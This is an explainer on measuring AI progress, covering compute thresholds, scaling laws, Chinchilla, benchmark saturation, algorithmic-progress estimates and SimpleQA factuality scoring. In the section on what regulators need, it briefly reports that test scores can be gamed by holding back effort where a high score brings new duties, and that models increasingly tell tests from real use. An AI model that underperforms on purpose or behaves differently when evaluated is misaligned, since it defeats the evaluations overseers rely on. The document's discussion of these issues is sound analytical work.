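# How to measure AI progress: model size, experience, reliability and task duration

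## What it means to measure AI progress

AI progress is the growth over time in what AI systems can do. Researchers measure it to compare systems and to forecast what later ones will do, and governments measure it to decide which systems need oversight. For years both measured progress mainly by the size of a model and the amount of computation used to train it. Since 2024 researchers have argued for other measures, such as how often a system states facts correctly, how long a task it can finish, how consistently it works and how much it learns from acting. The choice of measure affects which systems a law covers, because a threshold based on size covers different systems from one based on ability. It also affects forecasts, since two forecasters who extrapolate from different measures can predict different dates for the same milestone.

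### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs with examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. "Model size" usually means the number of parameters.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres. An A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand of these chips would take about a year to complete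 a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

Most of this computation goes into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of text and other data. Post-training then refines the model. One method is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

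Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes "reasoning" systems that use extra inference compute to work through intermediate steps before they answer. A model can therefore perform better with more inference compute, even though its parameters stay the same.

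An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to act over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is often the share of tasks a model gets right.

### What goes in and what comes out

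Size-based measures, such as parameters, training data and training compute, describe what developers put into a model. Outcome measures describe what the system does, such as the tasks it completes, the facts it states correctly and the work that a client accepts.

Two developers can spend the same amount on training and get models of very different ability, and the developer with the smaller budget may get the better model. One reason is that better training methods let developers reach a given level of performance with less computation. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, which passes on much of the larger model's ability cheaply once someone has paid to train the larger model. Training spending also leaves out the extra inference compute that improves a model's answers after training has ended.

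Input measures, such as model size, have the advantage that developers know them before anyone tests the model. Outcome measures, such as reliability, are available only after testing, and they depend on which tasks the testers choose.

### Why benchmarks wear out

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how MMLU, a test of knowledge in subjects from genetics to international law, became saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that chance could explain the differences, and companies have stopped reporting the score.

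*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores cannot reliably distinguish the top models and those models score near the highest level the test seems to allow. If the top models have similar scores well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

They also constructed a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how much chance alone moves it. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. For example, if the best model scores 93% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 90%, the index is 0.89, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth best scored 70%, the index would be 0.02.

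On this basis, Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks, and more often in older ones. That figure depends heavily on their choice to replace the number of questions in each test with its square root, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. A 400-question test counts as if it had 20. With all 400 questions counted, the index in the example drops from 0.89 to 0.10. When they switched to full counts in a sensitivity check, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking from least to most saturated changed little. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

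It is harder to establish why scores climb so fast. Models do improve, but they may also have seen the questions during training, which researchers call data contamination. Developers also work towards the tests they will be judged by. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) observes that benchmarks steer progress as well as measure it. Akhtar and colleagues found little sign that keeping test questions private delays saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks had private test sets, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

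The obvious remedy is a harder test, but that takes money and months to build. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks, Tom Adamczewski describes his work on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. He meant it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before it was released. His colleague Greg Burnham replies that even a test saturated on release is useful, because it provides a number in place of a vague impression of what models can do.

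Old tests may also provide information beyond their scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether the way a model solves easy tasks predicts how well it does on hard ones. The researchers kept only tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and only correct solutions to them. Another language model then compared these solutions in pairs. Predictions based on the comparisons had less than a fifth of the error of baseline predictions based only on the saturated scores. But the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked differently from the models it had learned from. This is a weakness because a measure of progress should detect advances that come from new kinds of models.

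Researchers tend to start by measuring what is easy to test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can solve within hours. Software can mark thousands of short answers every time a new model appears, while a legal opinion needs a qualified reader, and two qualified readers may disagree. An automatic check can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so developers can train models directly on the kind of task that benchmarks cover best. Scores on such tasks may then rise faster than ability on other tasks.

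Much paid work is different because, as Lee points out, real tasks connect to other tasks and involve other people, goals shift along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) proposes testing agents on long tasks in real settings, such as developing and publishing a mobile app, because closed test environments lose some construct validity (how well a test measures what it is meant to measure). Human judges can also follow set criteria. Epoch AI notes that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for human contestants.

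### What a forecaster needs and what a regulator needs

A forecaster needs a long series of measurements on a comparable scale, and the series has to predict something that matters.

Once models saturate a benchmark, its scores can no longer track their progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks statistically so that models that never took the same test can be placed on one scale. But it is hard to interpret a point on such a scale. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most scores lack natural units. If a test contains many problems of similar difficulty, scores will jump when models master that level, whatever the underlying pace of progress. A ten-point gain early on may then represent much more or much less progress than a ten-point gain later, and a line drawn through the scores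 has no clear meaning. Pooling may not fix this, because benchmarks resemble one another. The post suggests that twenty benchmarks showing the same trend might be worth only three independent observations. That figure is a guess, and the author disclaims any real background in statistics, but the point about units does not depend on it. Units from outside the test, such as money earned or the hours a person would need, avoid part of the problem. This is one attraction of the time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete.

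Even a long series of comparable measurements may track the wrong thing. If a model solves half the problems in a mathematics benchmark, that does not mean mathematics is halfway to being automated. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between performance in controlled tests and in real conditions the "evaluation gap". A measure is useful to a forecaster if it predicts what happens in real conditions.

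A regulator needs a measure that is available early, that outsiders can check, that companies cannot easily game and that is related to harm. Heim and Koessler examine these four features, among others, in their case for compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a law imposes duties.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which matters because some duties, such as notifying the authorities or protecting a model from theft, lose much of their value if they begin only after release. The developer has an interest in the answer, but the firm that supplies the computing power can confirm how much was used without learning how the model works. A company can cut its training compute to stay under a limit, but it will generally end up with a weaker model. Test scores are easier to game, because a developer may train on the questions or hold back effort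 in a test where a high score would bring new duties. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. Direct tests of dangerous abilities are closer measures of harm, but they are harder to carry out and can't give full results until there is a model to test. Forecasters can revise their estimates when those results arrive, but regulators who must decide in advance which developers to supervise often can't wait for them.

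### Two meanings of "experience"

The word "experience" has two meanings in this debate. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, use it for what a system learns from. They predict a generation of agents that will learn mainly by acting, whereas today's language models have learned mostly from text and examples that people produced. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their definition of experience as "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment".

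Other people use "experience" to mean the record of how systems perform in real use. An agent that handles customer complaints gains experience in Silver and Sutton's sense if it tries different replies, observes which ones settle the complaint and changes its behaviour accordingly. The company's record of how many complaints the agent settled, and how many a human had to take over, is evidence from real work, even if the agent learned nothing from it. Experience that a system learns from is an input, like training data, and a large amount of it doesn't prove ability. The company's record measures outcomes, which are close to the benefits and harms that people care about, but it builds up only after the system is in use.

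### Replace, supplement or keep

The dispute over size-based measures is about how well size still predicts ability. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, and less from larger models alone, which is an argument for replacing these measures. Sara Hooker warned in 2024 that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. But Bengio and colleagues also find that more computation in initial training still improves models. That is an argument for keeping the measures, as are scaling laws, the statistical regularities that link training compute to performance. Heim and Koessler take a middle position. They argue that training compute should decide which models get a closer look, and that capability tests should help decide which safeguards those models need. They wrote in 2024, before the shift that Bengio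 and colleagues describe, but they advised regulators to rely more on other metrics if compute became a worse guide to risk.

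## Model size and training compute as the yardstick, 2020 to 2025

Researchers came to treat size as a measure of ability largely because of scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that performance rose smoothly and predictably with parameter count, training data and compute.

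### What the first scaling laws measured

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to the token that did come next. Kaplan and colleagues used the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gives a probability of one tenth, the loss is 2.30.

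With plenty of data, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar laws held for data and compute, with exponents of −0.095 and −0.050.

A model's loss depended much more on the number of parameters than on their arrangement. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few per cent. The parameter count was therefore a convenient yardstick, because it could stand in for most of a model's design.

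They also supplied the usual estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Developers took a similar approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Jurassic-1 178 billion and Gopher 280 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens. As long as developers used roughly the same amount of data, ranking models by parameters gave the same order as ranking them by compute.

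### Why the parameter count failed first

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice was wrong. The team, at the AI laboratory DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee every word of a text. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

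Because the terms are added together, a larger model can't make up for too little data. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the third doesn't change. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so a model with twice the parameters should be trained on twice the tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

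The two teams disagreed mainly because of the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments to the model smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their runs and took the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter one. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a short run does better with a schedule that matches its length. The mid-run losses were therefore too high, which skewed the advice towards larger models. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' runs also used models of under 100 million parameters, and the best balance between model size and training data shifts somewhat as models grow.

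DeepMind tested the new advice on Gopher, its own 280-billion-parameter model. It trained a second model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The compute formula gives:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. Their more detailed count for Gopher is 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and an earlier count was 5.76 × 10^23, so the simple formula somewhat underestimates this model's compute. For smaller models, the formula came within about 10% of the detailed count.

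Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a knowledge test that later models saturated, and Gopher scored 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. The loss formula helps explain these results. Gopher's limited size adds only 0.05 to its loss, while its limited data adds 0.25. For Chinchilla, the corresponding figures are 0.08 and 0.16. Chinchilla, though smaller, therefore has a lower total predicted loss, 1.94 compared with Gopher's 1.99.

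The table compares these two models with GPT-3 and with MT-NLG, the largest model of its type at the time. HellaSwag tests common sense, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The compute figures come from the simple formula.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 78.9% | 76.2% |
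| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 79.2% | 74.5% |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 80.2% | 76.6% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 80.8% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla has the fewest parameters and the best scores. It also used a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, which may explain some of its advantage over Gopher. DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at large scale, and its three estimation methods put the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, still far below Gopher's 280 billion.

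Training compute took over as the yardstick because it depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data, and lawmakers later used it to set thresholds. But compute is a fair guide to ability only if developers divide it sensibly between model size and data. In the table, MT-NLG used nearly 50% more compute than Chinchilla and did no better on either test.

Since then, many developers have deliberately departed from the 20-token rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Suppose a developer spent Chinchilla's budget training a model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The fitted formula predicts a loss of about 1.96, slightly worse than Chinchilla's but better than Gopher's. The model would have a fortieth of Gopher's parameters and cost roughly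 a tenth as much to run as Chinchilla. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula, but it shows why a company with many users might accept a slightly weaker model for the same training budget.

### What loss leaves out

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but people use models for other things. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is less than 0.06, a number that would mean nothing to a user. Chinchilla still scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, though the gain was uneven across subjects. It did better on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

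Better prediction also left the toxicity of generated text almost unchanged. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 samples of text from Chinchilla and scored them for toxicity with an automatic classifier. The average score was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, which was worse at predicting text.

Test scores were harder to predict than loss. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed both scores in March 2022.

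Loss has limits even as a measure of prediction. It depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, so the losses of two models with different token sets aren't directly comparable. A model trained on more text is also more likely to have seen the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues raise this problem about their own result and give more weight to MMLU and similar tests, where they consider such leakage less of a concern.

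### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at five times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. Over the whole period, the compute trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold.

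Training costs have grown more slowly than training compute, by 3.5 times a year, because chips have improved. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying the two rates implies that compute grows about 5.2 times a year, close to the measured figure, although the cost and chip data cover different years.

Developers have also trained for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and it expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

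Chip supply may also become a limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, can increase their compute faster than the world's total supply grows because they still hold a modest share of it. Once they hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production.

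The fivefold rate describes the largest training runs, and these have not always produced the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At five times a year, compute would have grown about 56-fold over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat the best competing models that had used less.

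### Sparse models and distilled models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so its total parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute it uses. Hoffmann and colleagues mention the Switch Transformer, which predates Chinchilla and had 1.7 trillion parameters but needed relatively little compute for its size.

If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N in the compute formula has to count only those parameters. A model that has a trillion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary 40-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. But it may well perform better, because it has more parameters to draw on across different tokens. In that case, its performance falls between what its total size and its training compute would suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues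 cite research in which this advantage shrank as models grew, but they note that the research kept the amount of training data fixed and may have underestimated the benefit.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, makes training compute harder to count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the original model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

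Neither way of counting is clearly right. A company that already has the large model pays only to train the small one, but measuring what it took to reach a given level of ability for the first time requires counting both. The problem grows as developers use large models to write training data for small ones, because few outsiders know which models contributed what.

### How much less compute the same ability needs

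Better training methods and data weaken the link between training compute and performance for every kind of model. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. An early study by Ho and other researchers, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found a factor of about three for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites this estimate along with a guess of about four from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of around three from a study of model prices.

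Ho and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with the common scale that they had built from many benchmarks. They assumed that ability follows

ability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for frontier models and found that it rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about six a year.

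The weak point of the estimate is k, because each generation supplied only four models. Using the k from LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold improvement per year, while using the k from LLaMA 3.1 gives a 20-fold one. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement per year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, reaches higher figures with a different method. For each of several levels on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least training compute. The slope of the line through these models shows how fast the required compute fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

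A reader of the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the method seemed unreliable, because its results for individual levels ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. The reader also thought two models had skewed the results, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had apparently used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted that these models did not drive the result, but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models may fit the benchmarks better than they fit other work. Even so, the reader forecast roughly a thirteenfold fall for one level over the next year.

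| Source | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, on updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60, depending on the average; overall guess 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval for the guess) |
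| Epoch AI | One author's guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

Much of the gap between Ho and colleagues' estimate and MIRI's comes from what they measure. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models and asked how much leading developers gain from better methods. MIRI asked how little compute others need to catch up once someone has achieved a result, and distillation is one of the main ways to do that. Both figures could be right. A year of better methods may give a sixfold gain to a developer trying something new and a 20-fold gain to one copying last year's achievement.

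At either rate, a fixed amount of compute soon becomes a poor sign of ability. If an ability first takes 10^25 FLOP, two years later it would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP if the compute needed falls by a factor of six a year, or 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP if it falls by a factor of 20.

Some researchers try to correct the measure with "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency. That gain is less certain than the compute figure itself. With compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year if the efficiency factor is three, and 100-fold if it is 20.

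The gains from better methods may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from using the same few inventions at ever larger scale.

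By this account, most of the gains came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and from the rebalancing of model size and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed. But the researchers ran experiments only up to about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10^23, which is 100,000 times more compute. In their 2024 study, Ho and other researchers attributed a much smaller share to the transformer, about a fifth of the gains over nine years.

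Better data may explain much of the rest. Epoch AI points to the shift from raw web pages to filtered and machine-written text aimed at tasks developers care about. If the gains come from better data, developers can improve their models quickly without larger training runs.

### Reasoning models and the case of GPT-5

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model's score depends on how much it reasons as well as on its training. On the index that MIRI used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it did not. One point on a chart of training compute against ability cannot represent both scores.

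Every model that set a new high on the scale of Ho and colleagues after October 2024 was a reasoning model. On Epoch AI's index, which grew out of that work, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models.

Most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The estimate is rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

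OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the last. Another such step would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 was still clearly better than GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, in its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about as large as a typical year of progress at the frontier.

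OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments and high-quality data than OpenAI had time for. Competition was strong, especially in coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as a disaster.

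Whether GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 depends on what "training compute" includes. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and by that measure GPT-5 used less. But GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, because OpenAI's spending on research compute, which also covers experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

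### The case for compute

When a developer keeps the same recipe, more compute still gives a better model. In the LLaMA families, ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. At the average slope, k, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points of ability, or about eight months of progress at the frontier.

The same straight line appears across models from many developers, but this is weaker evidence of compute's effect. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so in a chart of all models, some of the improvement from better methods looks like an effect of compute. Ho and colleagues used families of similar models for this reason.

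GPT-4.5 looks less like a failure of scaling when its results are compared with what its compute would predict. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months to estimate how performance grows with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and its results matched the prediction or slightly exceeded it. In the scores from Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 gained 0.49 over GPT-4, where compute alone would give about 0.39. But nearly two years separated the models, and better methods should have added more than the remaining 0.10.

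Defenders of compute as a yardstick can also argue that the new techniques use a lot of it. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, and a reasoning model uses compute on every answer. Post-training could grow quickly in 2025 because it started as a tiny share of training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training soon becomes a large share of the total, and further progress then requires a larger total. Epoch AI therefore saw GPT-5 as a temporary exception and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

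If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, better methods also need large training runs to show their full value. Epoch AI adds that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. On this view, compute and better methods depend on each other, and a measure that ignored compute would miss a main cause of progress.

AI companies behave as if compute matters. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

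These are good arguments that compute drives progress, but a yardstick also has to distinguish one model from another. Anthropic's compute bill covers experiments and serving customers as well as training, and it doesn't show whether one Claude model is better than the last. Epoch AI also observes that in a recent year capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

Adding inference compute to the total wouldn't be enough either, because raw operations are a poor measure of chips' capacity to run agents. That capacity also depends on fast memory and fast connections between chips. When Epoch AI took these into account, it found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

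### Developers no longer publish the figures

The compute formula requires the number of parameters and training tokens. DeepMind published both for Gopher and Chinchilla, so anyone can check the comparison. Developers have not published these figures for most leading models since then, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

Price is one clue to a model's size. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, notes that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $5 for GPT-4o, and suggests that the difference reflects the model's size. Output tokens cost ten times as much as GPT-4o's. But price also depends on profit margins and on how efficiently a company runs its chips. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster of chips had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, which suggests a very large training run but doesn't show how large.

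The gaps also affect the research. MIRI's post leaves out closed models that have no good compute estimate. It acknowledges that o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, which would have made progress at that level look slower. Epoch AI's conclusion about GPT-5 is an estimate, qualified with the word "likely".

The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for any closed frontier model of 2026. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI tested on real office tasks in November 2026, but outsiders still can't check the forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. A government can require developers to report their training compute in confidence, but researchers without that power can only measure what the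 finished systems do.

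## Factual reliability: counting wrong answers as well as right ones, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can check a model's answers without knowing how the developer trained it. Factual reliability covers how often a model's statements are true and how often it declines to answer when its answer would otherwise be wrong.

### How SimpleQA works

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the only right answer is Michio Sugeno.

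Annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the team dropped the question if the two answers differed. To keep the test hard, annotators could use a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong.

A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the finished questions. This check suggested that about 3% had faults, such as ambiguous wording or conflicting reputable sources. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) also points to wrong reference answers, an uneven mix of topics and repetitive questions, and offers a cleaned version with 1,000 questions.

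A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A response that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect, even if it hedges. A response that neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

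Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A false answer and an admission of ignorance both count as zero, so accuracy can't distinguish a careful model from one that always guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
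| No answer | 52% | 1% |

By accuracy, the older o4-mini is slightly better, but it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. It gives models only a small incentive to leave uncertain questions unanswered, because an extra guess raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so guesses with a 20% chance of being right would have raised its score on average. The researchers acknowledged that the F-score can reward guessing and suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

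### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-training creates hallucinations and that the usual scoring rules give developers little reason to remove them.

Their argument about pre-training begins with a generous assumption, that the training text contains no errors. They then compare generating a valid response with sorting responses into valid and false ones. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every response a probability. If the probability is above a cutoff, the response counts as valid. A model that sorts badly can't reliably separate true responses from false ones, so it will also generate some false ones. In slightly simplified form, the result is:

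share of false responses ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

The sorting error is how often the model misclassifies responses when half are valid and half are random false ones. V and E are the numbers of valid and false responses to a question. For a birthday, V/E is only 2/364, because there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates.

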